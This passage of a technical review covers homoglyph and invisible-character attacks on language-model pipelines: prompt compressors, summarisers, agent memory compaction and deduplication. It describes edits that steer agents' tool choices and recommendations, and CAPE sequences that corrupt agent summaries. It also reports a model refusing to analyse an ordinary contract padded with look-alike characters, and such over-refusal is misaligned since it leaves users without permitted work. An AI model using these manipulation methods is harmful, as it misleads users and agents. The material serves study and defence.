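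One published example shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart. The original passage gives the price of a television advertisement as "$5 million", and the compressed version keeps that phrase. The edited passage gives the price as "$x5c million", and the compressed version keeps only "5". The unedited word "million" could have been crowded out. But the x and c also disappeared, and a simple surprisal rule would be expected to keep such odd letters. A person reading the full edited sentence would not know the price either.

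The main results don't include a test in which the answering model read the edited passages uncompressed. Garbled text, rather than the compressor's deletions, may therefore have caused some of the changed answers. Random changes rarely succeeded, which suggests that garbling alone was not the main cause, but the search may have found more damaging edits than the random changes did.

Several other printed edits are plainly visible, such as "/lightweight ?titanium" in a description of a phone. The token-level edits still scored 0.986 out of 1 for stealthiness. Half of that score depends on how few characters changed and half on the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and edited texts, so it doesn't measure what a person would notice. In a passage of 1,000 characters, two changed characters give 0.998 on the first half, whether they are perfect look-alikes or stray slashes.

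Liu and colleagues compared synonyms, punctuation and connecting words separately, but they did not break down the token-level edits by type. They therefore have no result for homoglyphs alone, and the success rates of 0.73 and 0.55 can't be used to estimate the success rate of substituting a Cyrillic о.

### Product recommendations

In a second experiment, the answering model had to choose the best of five descriptions of products or software tools. GPT-4o-mini had written the descriptions for 200 categories, using real ones as examples. The researchers edited one description to make the model either choose it or stop choosing it.

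With token-level edits, promotion succeeded in 65% of cases with Selective Context and 63% with LLMLingua, while demotion succeeded in 95% and 92%. Without edits, the rates were 24% and 19%. Random character changes raised them to 36% and 31%, a larger effect than on the factual questions.

Demotion is easier than promotion because any of the other four descriptions can win. If compression had made the model choose at random, the former favourite would have lost its place 80 per cent of the time, while the description being promoted would have won only 20 per cent of the time. The promotion results are therefore more impressive. A homoglyph would also be better suited to promotion, because it could keep a favourable word in the shortened description, although the answering model might not be able to read that word.

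The researchers also tested two working agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Edits to a tool's description made one agent choose a different tool, and edits to a web page about phones changed the other agent's recommendation from an iPhone to a Samsung. Each is a single demonstration, so they show that the effect can occur outside a benchmark but not how often it does.

### Stronger answering models

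Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits work less well when the answering model is larger. The success rates for token-level edits on factual questions only partly support this.

| Answering model | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
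| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The paper's text puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama below 0.5, but its table does not. Model family seems to have mattered more than size, since that model did barely better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did far better than both.

A stronger model can sometimes make up for poor deletions. *Cross-Lingual Token Arbitrage* (2026) used LLMLingua-2 to cut programming tasks to about 60 per cent of their length. Accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo but by only 2 with GPT-4o. The study removed the lines that check each solution before compression and restored them afterwards, because deletions would have corrupted them. Developers could protect safety warnings the same way if they know in advance where the warnings are.

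No answering model can reliably recover a deleted "not" from "valve safe", though, because the remaining words fit both a warning and an assurance. A model that receives "valve nо safe" has more evidence of the original meaning.

### Tests of defences

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of detecting edited text before compression. Measuring the perplexity of the whole input with GPT-2 caught 1.8 per cent of the token-level edits in the factual passages and 0 to 3.6 per cent of those in the product descriptions. Asking GPT-4o-mini whether the text looked natural and coherent caught 6.1 per cent in the passages and 3.2 to 5.4 per cent in the descriptions.

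Averaging explains much of the first result. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens with an average surprisal of 4 bits, or a perplexity of 16. With the invented numbers for the valve sentence, changing "not" to "nоt" adds two tokens and 20 bits. The average rises to 4.04 bits and the perplexity to about 16.4, a difference that any ordinary passage might show. Checking individual tokens would be more likely to find the 12-bit Cyrillic letter.

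The researchers also proposed making small, neutral changes to a text and checking whether the model's answer stayed the same. They found that this worked in some cases, but the outcome depended on which changes they made.

They did not test Unicode normalisation or a check for mixed scripts. A script check would flag the Cyrillic letter in "nоt" but not a typo or a slash, so it might stop only some of the token-level edits. Compression may also help against some hostile text. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that a compressor designed for security can expose a prompt's intention despite added noise.

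### Compression of other languages

None of these experiments shows how LLMLingua-2 scores a Cyrillic letter in an English word. The closest evidence comes from ordinary text in other languages. Lukauskas (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, tested it on 300 multiple-choice questions about short reading passages, using the same questions and passages in ten languages. The measure was the share of a passage's value that remained after compression:

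U = (accuracy with the compressed passage − accuracy with no passage) / (accuracy with the full passage − accuracy with no passage)

U is 1 if the compressed passage was as useful as the full one, and 0 if it was no more useful than having no passage. In Ukrainian, for example, GPT-5.4-mini answered 95.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the full passage and 69.3 per cent with none. With the passage cut to about a third, it answered 72.0 per cent correctly, so U is 2.7/25.7, or about 0.1. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second.

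| Language | Script | 75% requested | 50% requested | 33% requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.62 |
| Polish | Latin | 0.91 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.41 / 0.18 |
| Lithuanian | Latin | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.24 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.26 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.46 | −0.03 / 0.26 |

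The Ukrainian losses probably arose because the classifier learned from English text what to keep. When it kept about a third of each English passage, GPT-5.4-mini scored 85.7 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent when a program deleted words at random. In Ukrainian the classifier barely beat random deletion, by 72.0 per cent to 70.7. Cyrillic letters can't be the main cause, because Lithuanian, which uses Latin script, lost just as much. The compressor also split the languages into similar numbers of tokens, so token counts are unlikely to explain the losses.

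Lukauskas found support for this explanation in XProvence, a compressor trained on 16 languages. With GPT-5.4-mini, its first version showed no general disadvantage for languages other than English. XProvence also takes the question into account, which makes the task easier, so the comparison is not entirely fair to LLMLingua-2. However, two other compressors trained mainly on English showed the same weakness as LLMLingua-2.

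The loss seems to come more from damaged grammar than from missing facts. At the strongest setting, LLMLingua-2 kept 70 per cent of the tokens containing numbers in Lithuanian and 61 per cent in English, yet the Lithuanian passages became much less useful. Lukauskas suggests that the compressor deletes word endings that show who did what to whom. English conveys much of this through word order. A direct test of this idea was still in preparation.

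The audit suggests that developers shouldn't expect the classifier's English skill to extend to unfamiliar pieces, such as those in "nоt", just because its encoder was trained on many languages. But its results don't predict the effect of changing a single letter, because a Ukrainian passage consists of normal words that were common in XLM-R's training data, while "nоt" is a rare mix of alphabets surrounded by familiar English.

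The original LLMLingua failed differently, keeping 99 per cent of the Lithuanian text, so Lukauskas left it out of the main comparison. A small model trained mostly on English probably assigns high surprisal to Lithuanian throughout, which seems to fit the idea that the compressor keeps unfamiliar text because its surprisal is high. But a filter that ranks tokens within each segment should still delete its quota when every token has high surprisal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

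Other compressors also missed their targets without giving an error. The multilingual BERT version of LLMLingua-2, set to keep 75 per cent of the Chinese text, produced output 20 per cent longer than the original, measured in the answering model's tokens. The second version of XProvence returned nothing for 92 per cent of the Chinese passages at its stronger setting.

Newer answering models did not reduce the gap between English and the other languages. With half of the text requested, the average difference in U was 0.35 for GPT-5.6-luna and 0.27 for the older GPT-5.4-mini. The task mattered more than the model. When the models only had to identify the topic of a legal document, a twentieth of the text was enough in every language tested. Deleting a word such as "not" rarely hides a document's topic, but it can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

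Lukauskas recommends that developers record how much text the compressor keeps in each language. This would catch an empty output or an uncompressed page, and it might reveal a page in which someone had altered many words. It would not reveal the loss of one "not", because that shortens a long document by only one token.

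## Summarisers and agent memory

A summariser writes new text, whereas some compressors only delete tokens. It can therefore turn "The valve is nоt safe", where the "о" in "nоt" is Cyrillic, into "Do not use the valve", which contains no Cyrillic letters.

Agents depend on this kind of compression. Every step of a task adds something to an agent's record, such as a web page, a file or program output. Many agents use a model to summarise long pages as they retrieve them, and the record itself when it grows too long.

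### How an agent shortens its history

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how an agent handles a record that outgrows the context window, the most text its model can process at once. The agent runs a step called context compaction, which produces a shorter version of the record, and from then on sends the model only that version. Agents often compact before they reach the limit because models tend to use very long inputs less well.

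*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which tests whether users' instructions outlast this step, gives the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is a chosen fraction. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α at 0.8, compaction starts at 160,000 tokens, or about 123 pages of 1,300 tokens each. If every tenth word contained a look-alike and each page took 1,500 tokens, it would start after about 107 pages.

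The agent may keep the full record in storage, but it now works from the summary. If the summary omits the valve warning, the agent carries out the later steps without that warning. A long session also goes through compaction many times. If each round had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten rounds (0.95¹⁰).

A homoglyph may matter only in the first of these rounds, because later rounds work only from the summary. If the summariser writes "not" in ordinary letters, later rounds start from ordinary text, but if it writes that the valve is safe, they cannot recover the warning.

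### Why rewriting often repairs a letter

A model writes a summary one token at a time, and common words are usually more likely than odd fragments. Suppose it has interpreted the warning correctly and has written "The valve is". Using invented numbers, the single token "not" might have a probability of 0.9. The Cyrillic spelling would require n, о and t in turn, with probabilities of perhaps 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.009. The ordinary spelling would then be 100 times as likely. A request for exact quotations would narrow the gap by making the model more likely to copy the fragments.

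The model has to understand a word before it can repair it. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read fragments. They gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

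Zhuo and colleagues also put an invisible character after every character of the problems. Before solving a problem, some models wrote out a clean version in whole words or large pieces instead of copying it letter by letter. The researchers infer that these models had already recovered the meaning before they began to write.

Familiarity with a substitution probably helps too. Most of the small models in *TokSuite* lost more than half of their accuracy when given full-width letters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), converting text to full-width characters was the only typing error that did not lower the Japanese models' average accuracy. Full-width characters are common in Japanese text, so these models had probably seen many of them in training.

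### A developer's trial with contracts and medical instructions

In *The new DDoS*, the developer paultendo describes a day of tests in 2026 that came close to testing summarisation. He made more than 130 calls to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-instant, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the tests on contracts, he asked the models to summarise each clause in one or two sentences, list the clauses that created financial risk, and give the exact terms that defined the risk.

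The documents were a software licence, a consulting contract and discharge instructions for a heart patient. In the consulting contract, he altered words such as "not" and "without", whose loss would change the meaning of a clause. One clause said that the consultant's liability "shall not be limited" to the fees, so dropping "not" would have capped the liability at that amount. The discharge instructions contained "not" 28 times, including in a sentence telling the patient not to stop a medicine early.

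| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses recalled with 0, 3 or 12 letters swapped | 23 of 23 each time | 23 of 23 each time |
| Risk terms found, out of 30, with 0, 3 or 12 letters swapped | 28.9, 29.0, 28.8 | 26.2, 22.0, 28.0 |
| Altered words in the consulting contract read correctly, over five runs | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Altered "not" in the medical text read correctly | 28 of 28 in each of three runs | 28 of 28 in each of three runs |
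| Liability clause read correctly with 57% of the contract's small letters replaced | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Input tokens for that contract, ordinary and replaced | 881 and 4,567 | 975 and 5,209 |

Neither model reversed the meaning of a clause or an instruction. Sonnet found fewer risk terms with three swapped letters but more with twelve, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. paultendo attributes the models' success to context, since "shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid" has only one sensible reading in a contract.

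Replacing more than half of the lowercase letters with look-alikes made the contract take over five times as many input tokens, while altering only the 16 chosen words added 9 to 10 per cent. The total bill would rise by a smaller percentage than the input charge, because companies also charge for the text a model writes. With a fivefold increase in tokens, an agent that compacts at 160,000 tokens would reach that limit after about 24 pages instead of 123.

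GPT-5.2 never mentioned the odd characters while reviewing the consulting contract, whereas Sonnet pointed them out in four of five runs. A summary from GPT-5.2 would therefore have had the right meaning but given no hint that searching the original file for "not" would fail. When paultendo asked directly whether a document showed signs of tampering, both models found all the substitutions. He recommends asking about tampering separately and checking for documents that take far more tokens than their length suggests.

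Adding blocks of meaningless look-alike characters before and after the contract did stop one model. Sonnet refused to analyse the contract every time, even when the contract itself was in ordinary letters. GPT-5.2 handled the same files normally. An agent whose summariser refused in this way would have no summary.

Nearly all of these results concern two of the four models. Haiku recalled only 10 of the 23 clauses from the ordinary contract, so its results are a poor test of subtler effects. The contract had only 95 lines, which is far shorter than an agent's history. He also ran every test at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable, so five runs provide little more evidence than one. The cost finding supports the case for his own software library, which replaces look-alikes before a model reads them.

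The "not" tests also differed from the valve example. They replaced the n and the t with letters he had found to be identical in Apple's Geneva font but that readers would notice in most other fonts. A single Cyrillic о leaves more of the word intact, so the word should be easier to read.

### Names, digits and codes

Context shows that "nоt" means "not" because few other words fit. It helps much less with "Close valve В7", where the В is Cyrillic. A summariser might write B7 in ordinary characters, which is correct. It might copy the Cyrillic letter, and a later search for B7 would miss the instruction. Or, because Cyrillic В stands for the English v sound, it might write V7, which could be a different valve.

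Replacing look-alike characters can do harm when the odd spelling carries information. Suppose a security log records that the account "аdmin", spelled with a Cyrillic а, deleted some files. A summary that changes the name to "admin" attributes the impostor's actions to the real administrator. Passwords, file names and web addresses must also keep their exact characters, because another program will compare them character by character.

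Summaries also tend to lose such details however they are spelled. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction by summary discards exact numbers and exceptions to rules before it discards general statements. In its example, a summary keeps the fact that a cancer drug works against several targets but drops the measurements that distinguish them. If a code containing a look-alike disappears from a summary, the look-alike may not be the cause.

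### Digits replaced from memory

The May 2026 study *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* shows a model incorrectly repairing a digit. The researchers teach computer science and wanted to discourage students from pasting homework into chatbots. They collected 164 questions from 12 assignments, many from a well-known textbook, and used the 69 that needed no pictures. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini in the main experiment.

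At first the chatbots were hard to mislead. They could answer a famous question even when nearly every character was a look-alike. When a question was missing a word, they filled it in. Asked whether the product of a nonzero number and an irrational number is always irrational, they changed "nonzero number" to "nonzero rational number" and proved the textbook statement. The correct answer to the question as written is no, because √2 × √2 = 2.

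The researchers then changed the problems slightly, so that the textbook version no longer applied, and wrote the changed digit as a look-alike. The textbook version of a water-measuring puzzle starts with an 8-gallon jug. A person would read the altered version as 6 gallons, but Gemini solved it for 8. In another problem, ChatGPT read "7x" as x.

Using more look-alikes sometimes did less harm. When one numerator in a sum was a look-alike of 7, ChatGPT's reply included a note that some symbols had not displayed properly and used the textbook's 1 instead. When all four numerators were the same look-alike, ChatGPT treated them as π, factored out π and solved the problem correctly apart from the symbol.

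The researchers report that they could mislead both chatbots on every question. They needed an average of 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT and 1.67 with Gemini, and changed about three characters per attempt. These figures don't estimate how often a stray homoglyph would mislead a model, because the researchers had picked look-alikes that the chatbots failed to identify and could keep trying until an answer was wrong. The smallest number of changed characters was zero, which suggests that at least one question produced a wrong answer without any look-alikes.

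The study doesn't report how the chatbots did on the changed problems written in ordinary digits, so readers can't separate the effect of the look-alikes from the difficulty of the new problems. It also doesn't give model versions, and its charts refer to 164 questions although the experiment used 69.

The individual examples are still informative because they show the model filling a gap from memory. A summariser could make the same mistake with a maintenance report that sets an unusual pressure limit. If it could not read one of the digits, it might substitute the usual limit, and the summary would look normal.

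### Errors in the rewritten text

Zhuo and colleagues' experiment also shows how often rewriting goes wrong when a text is badly damaged. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B solved 94.1 per cent of the clean maths problems, but 43.4 per cent when an invisible character followed every character. The researchers sorted its responses by whether it had first written out a clean version of the problem.

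| Clean version in the response | Share of responses | Correct answers within that group |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 22.4% | 93% |
| Contained errors or left out something important | 44.9% | 28% |
| None | 32.7% | 33% |

When the model restored the text accurately, it nearly always solved the problem, but faulty restorations were twice as common as accurate ones. Telling the model to remove the noise before solving the problem raised overall accuracy to 66.0 per cent, and giving it a worked example raised accuracy to 78.8 per cent. A summariser might also benefit from restoring the text first, although writing out a long document before summarising it would take much more computation.

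The damage was worse in longer text. Zhuo and colleagues added irrelevant background text to the problems and put invisible characters in it as well. With the longest addition, accuracy fell from 43.4 to 5.2 per cent, while on clean text it hardly changed. An agent's history is far longer than a school maths problem, so results from short documents may underestimate the damage to a heavily altered history. A few scattered homoglyphs damage far less of the text than the invisible characters did in this test.

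### The missing test

Searches of preprint servers and the web in October 2026 found no test of homoglyphs in an agent's compaction step or in a current model's summary of a long document. The 2023 Cambridge test used older summarisation models and heavily altered articles, and paultendo's test used short contracts. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool that can make 68 kinds of change to a text, including homoglyphs, but the paper evaluates the tool itself and does not test any summarisers.

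Tran's preliminary results suggest that such a test should check individual facts. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers to a set of science questions, but average accuracy stayed almost the same because about as many answers became correct as became wrong. A lost "not" could likewise go unnoticed in an average score for summaries. The test would also need repeated summaries of the ordinary text, to show how much they vary without look-alikes.

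### CAPE: unreliable summaries as protection

The closest experiment on agents uses invisible characters instead of homoglyphs. *Out of Sight* (Wang, July 2026), a preprint from Beihang University, presents CAPE, a method for publishers who don't want agents to collect and reuse their text. People see the page as usual, but an agent's summary of it is unreliable.

CAPE inserts a sequence of invisible characters that is one-twentieth as long as the text. It first searches for effective sequences on open models whose internal probabilities it can measure, favouring those that make the model less certain of what to write next and less likely to produce normal prose. It then combines and varies the best ones, and a small ranking model selects which to try on the target system. The target's summaries are used to improve the ranking, and the process repeats for up to 100 requests per document.

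Wang's measure of information loss compares the summary of the protected text with the summary of the ordinary text:

information loss = ½ × [(F₀ − F₁) + (K₀ − K₁)]

F is the share of the source's facts that a reader could recover from the summary, and K is the share of key items, such as names, numbers and conditions, that remain usable. The subscript 0 marks the ordinary text and 1 the protected text. If F fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and K from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss would be 50 per cent.

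| Model and content | Random invisible characters | CAPE without adapting to the target | Full CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, long text | 1.4% | 30.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4.1, dialogue | 1.3% | 28.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.8% | 19.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, long text | 0.9% | 25.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, dialogue | 0.8% | 20.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, code | 0.6% | 15.1% | 34.1% |

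Wang also tested an agent, built with the LangGraph framework, that compressed each input into a memory and then carried out a task from that memory. CAPE reduced the agent's accuracy by 59.7 per cent in relative terms, so an agent that had scored 80 per cent would have scored about 32. Random invisible characters reduced accuracy by 2.1 per cent. In GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, CAPE reduced the success rate by 16.4 per cent and made 38.5 per cent of the outputs malformed.

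At this dose, hidden characters have almost no effect unless someone has optimised their order. Even when Wang increased the random characters to one-fifth of the text's length, damage to the output's wording stayed below 2 per cent on all four systems. But in Zhuo and colleagues' tests, adding one random invisible character after every character cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy with extended reasoning from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent, and adding three cut it to 2.2 per cent. Quantity and position probably both matter, because CAPE puts its characters together in one place and leaves nearly every word whole, while Zhuo and colleagues broke up every word.

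None of these figures applies to homoglyphs, which only make individual words harder to read. CAPE leaves the visible words unchanged and disrupts how the model writes the summary as a whole.

One printed example summarises a conversation about how to train a dialogue system. The ordinary summary says that a method called PPO should not be the main one, but the summary of the protected text recommends PPO as the only main method. This reverses the meaning, as when the valve warning loses its "not", but here a reader would see that something was wrong because the summary also contains broken characters and passages about satellites and volcanoes.

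Some of its lines read like orders to write nonsense, such as "Do not preserve meaning. Introduce contradictions." Invisible characters that carry no message are unlikely to produce such lines, so an independent replication would be useful, preferably with models newer than GPT-4.1.

A publisher can't know which system will collect a page, so Wang joined the sequences for all four tested systems into one. This lengthened the hidden text to a fifth of the document, and the measured information losses were 34.2 to 57.1 per cent. The experiments assume that the crawler passes the text to its summariser unchanged. Wang concedes that a determined crawler could strip the invisible characters first, and leaves testing this to future work. For ordinary English prose, stripping them would presumably restore the original summary.

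Wang argues that routine stripping could damage code and other text in which formatting characters matter. The protection could also obstruct auditors, academic crawlers and accessibility services. A blind reader who asked an assistant to summarise a protected page could get the same broken summary as the crawler.

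## Lossless compression, duplicate removal and training data

A lossless compressor keeps a look-alike letter exactly as it is, which usually makes the compressed file larger. The size of the increase depends on how the compressor saves space.

### Broken matches and extra bits

Most ZIP files use a method based on LZ77, which Ziv and Lempel published in 1977. When a phrase repeats, LZ77 replaces the later copy with a reference that gives the distance back to the earlier copy and the number of bytes to take from it. If a manual has the sentence "The valve is not safe" on every page, the compressed file stores the full sentence once and a short reference for each later page.

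If one page has the Cyrillic о, the match stops after "The valve is n". The compressor then writes a reference for those 14 characters, the bytes D0 and BE in full, and a second reference for "t safe". If a later page has the same altered spelling, one reference is enough, because the altered sentence now appears in the earlier text.

Consistent swaps therefore add little to the compressed size, while varied ones keep preventing the compressor from matching repeated text. Ten letters of the sentence have close look-alikes (three e's, two a's, two s's, T, i and o), so it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible spellings. If a spelling were chosen at random each time the sentence appeared in a manual, the same one would rarely appear twice.

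Other compressors use a language model's predictions. A technique called arithmetic coding lets them spend about as many bits on each token as its surprisal. With the invented probabilities from the section on prompt compressors, the two versions of the sentence cost:

- ordinary: 3 + 10 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 24 bits
- look-alike: 3 + 10 + 2 + 10 + 12 + 1 + 6 = 44 bits

The swap adds one byte to 21 in plain UTF-8, about 5 per cent, but here it adds 83 per cent. As with LLMLingua, repeated swaps may become easier to predict, in which case later ones would add less.

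To decompress the file, the program runs the same model, obtains the same probabilities and recovers the tokens one by one. This restores the original only if the tokeniser is reversible. A tokeniser that applies NFKC turns a full-width ｏ into an ordinary o before the model runs, so the program would have to store the difference separately.

### Shortening a prompt without losing anything

Harvill, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens*, applied the idea behind LZ77 to prompts. Their program looks for runs of tokens that repeat, replaces each copy with a single new "meta-token", and puts a dictionary at the start of the prompt that lists what each meta-token stands for. A run of N tokens that appears K times takes N × K tokens in the original. The dictionary entry takes 1 + N and the replacements take K, so the exchange saves space when

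N × K > 1 + N + K

If a prompt contains the valve warning four times, at five tokens each, the program can shorten these 20 tokens to 1 + 5 + 4 = 10. If one of the four has a Cyrillic о and takes seven tokens, the total starts at 22, and the program can replace only the other three. The result is 1 + 5 + 3 + 7 = 16 tokens, with the Cyrillic о still in place.

The method shortened the inputs for two tasks by 27 and 18 per cent on average. In one task, a small model answered questions about tree diagrams written as text, where every character matters. After training on the new format, the model listed all the children of a node correctly in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent for uncompressed diagrams. When LLMLingua-2 deleted the same share of the tokens, the figure was 36.6 per cent. Lossless shortening would also suit valve numbers and file names, where every character matters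 too, but it saves much less than deletion can, and the answering model has to be trained on the format first.

### Exact copies

Duplicate removal shrinks a collection of documents by dropping copies. Developers of language models use it because so much web text is repeated. *CCNet* (2019), which describes a pipeline for turning web pages into training data, found that repeated paragraphs made up 70 per cent of the text in a snapshot of the web.

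The simplest method computes a fixed-length number, called a hash, from each text. Identical texts always have the same hash, so the program only needs to compare these short numbers. CCNet's pipeline uses the first 64 bits of a standard hash called SHA-1. Changing a single byte produces an unrelated hash, so the two valve sentences would count as different texts.

Before CCNet's pipeline hashes paragraphs to find duplicates, it puts them in lower case, replaces numbers with 0, and removes punctuation and accents. "Valve 7 is not safe!" and "Valve 3 is not safe" both become "valve 0 is not safe", so the pipeline drops one of them, although they warn about different valves. It would keep "Valve 7 is nоt safe", written with a Cyrillic о in "nоt", even though it repeats the first warning, because none of these steps replaces that letter with a Latin o.

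### Shingles, Jaccard similarity and MinHash

To find texts that are nearly the same, a program can cut each one into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words or characters. A text of 100 words has 98 three-word shingles: words 1 to 3, words 2 to 4, and so on. The program then compares the two sets of shingles, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of shingles in both A and B) / (number of shingles in A or B or both)

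Suppose all the shingles in the text are different, and a copy has a Cyrillic look-alike in one word that isn't near the start or end of the text. Three shingles contain that word, so the two versions share 95 shingles and each has three of its own. J is then 95/101, or 0.94. If ten words have look-alikes, spaced ten words apart, 30 shingles change and the versions share only 68. J falls to 68/128, or 0.53, although a reader would see no difference.

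Comparing every pair of documents this way would take too long for a large collection, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. The program hashes every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each distinct shingle in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two documents have the same minimum exactly when that shingle appears in both, which happens with probability J. Repeating this with, say, 100 different hash functions and taking the fraction that match gives an estimate of J.

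A second shortcut decides which pairs to compare. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) keeps 112 minimum hashes per document and divides them into 14 bands of eight. It compares two documents only if all eight hashes match in at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

It treats the pair as duplicates if the estimated similarity is at least 0.8. The table shows these settings applied to the example of 100 words and three-word shingles.

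| Words with a look-alike | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a comparison | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.94 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| 3 | 89 | 0.83 | 97% | Yes |
| 4 | 86 | 0.78 | 88% | No |
| 10 | 68 | 0.53 | 9% | No |

A single stray letter rarely matters, then, but a text with one altered word in ten escapes detection. The result depends on the type of shingle, however, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* uses runs of five characters. If the 100 words take up 600 characters, they have 596 such runs, and ten swapped letters alter 50 of them. Ignoring repeats, J is 546/646, or about 0.85, so this pipeline would probably still recognise the copy. A swapped letter alters only the character runs within a few letters of it, whereas each word shingle it alters covers three whole words.

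Near-duplicate removal can also merge texts that mean opposite things. Deleting "not" from the middle of the 100-word text removes three shingles and creates two new ones, so J is 95/100, or 0.95. The edited text, which now calls the valve safe, is therefore scored as slightly closer to the original than the text with a Cyrillic о in "not". The pipeline would keep only one version from the group, possibly the wrong one.

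### What pipelines clean first

Other published pipelines clean their text in different ways before they look for duplicates:

- *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a collection in the Nordic languages, removes non-printing characters, makes all spaces the same and applies NFC. It chose NFC because this form does not destroy information.
- *Matina* (2025), a Persian collection, unifies the days of the week and removes numbers and symbols, so that sites which repost similar material every day produce matching text.
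- *Koala* (2023), an index for finding overlaps with training collections, normalises punctuation and removes non-printing characters only after it has removed duplicates.

Because the Nordic pipeline removes invisible characters first, it can match a page with a copy that differs only in a soft hyphen. With Koala's order, stray invisible characters can still prevent two copies from matching. None of the listed steps turns a Cyrillic о into a Latin one.

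The size of the shingles also matters. Koala compares single words but requires a similarity above 0.95. In a text of 100 different words, altering three lowers J to 97/103, or 0.94, just below the threshold. *Matina* uses runs of 13 tokens. If these are whole words, a 100-word text has 88 runs, and altering one word in the middle changes 13 of them, which lowers J to 0.74.

Some pipelines combine several methods. *MAP-Neo* (2024) removes exact copies and near-duplicates, then repeated paragraphs and passages, because MinHash works poorly on documents that share only a part. If a look-alike replaces a letter in one copy of a repeated passage, it splits the match into two shorter ones, and a method that looks for long exact matches might miss both.

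A single copy that escapes duplicate removal adds little to a collection of billions of pages. The effect could be larger for a text that appears many times with different character substitutions, because models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

### Split word counts in language corpora

Linguists merge copies on a smaller scale when they count how often each word occurs in a corpus, a collection of texts for studying language. Di Cristofaro, whose test of three word-counting programs appears in the first section, also examined 6,163 real Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands. The posts contained 199,666 tokens, which in the linguist's sense are words, punctuation marks and emoji.

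He found 899 homoglyphs, of which 765 came from one brand, Forever 21. The other 12 brands together used 134, or about one per 1,300 tokens, and one of them used none. An average over the whole corpus would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for any particular brand.

Even a rare difference can split the count of an important word. The brand name Chloé appeared 256 times with é as a single code point and 11 times as an e followed by a separate accent. Two of the programs listed these as different words. Normalisation merged them into one entry with a count of 267.

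The order of the steps also mattered here. Sketch Engine normalised an instance of "president's" written with unusual characters but apparently did not split the result again, so it listed "president's" as a separate word instead of counting it under "president" and "'s".

Di Cristofaro recommends NFKC for this kind of research, despite its reputation for destroying information, and suggests storing the original spelling in a tag beside the normalised word. Researchers can then count the normalised words without losing the original spellings.

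The study covers only characters that NFKC can unify. It leaves out Unicode's list of confusable characters on the grounds that they depend on the font and affect only the human eye. But they can also affect software, because "nоt" with a Cyrillic о looks ordinary but gets a separate entry in a word list. The 899 homoglyphs therefore may not include every look-alike in the posts.

### Look-alikes as a watermark in training data

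*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposed a way for publishers to find out whether a company has trained a model on their documents. The method uses differences in the text that readers can't see but a model will learn.

The publisher first makes a secret random choice of look-alike letters and applies it to all the documents before releasing them. Wei and colleagues used 28 substitutions, limited to characters that looked identical in both Arial and Consolas. They tried two versions:

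- The global mark makes one random choice per letter. If it selects a, every a in the collection changes.
- The word-level mark makes separate choices for each different word. "Valve" might get a Cyrillic а while "safe" keeps its Latin one, and each word has the same spelling wherever it appears.

The global mark consists of 28 yes-or-no choices. The word-level mark has roughly 295,000, because 256 documents contained about 118,000 different words and an average word contains 2.5 replaceable letters.

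Both marks work because they change the tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser treats "dream" as one token, but replacing the "a" with a look-alike splits it into four. A model trained on many documents with the same mark becomes better at predicting these fragments.

### Testing for the mark

To test a model, the publisher measures its loss, or average surprisal per token, on the marked documents. Wei and colleagues calculated this over the last 512 tokens. The publisher then makes many unreleased versions of the same documents, each with a different random mark, and measures the model's loss on those. If the model was not trained on the marked documents, its loss should not tend to be lower for the secret mark than for the others.

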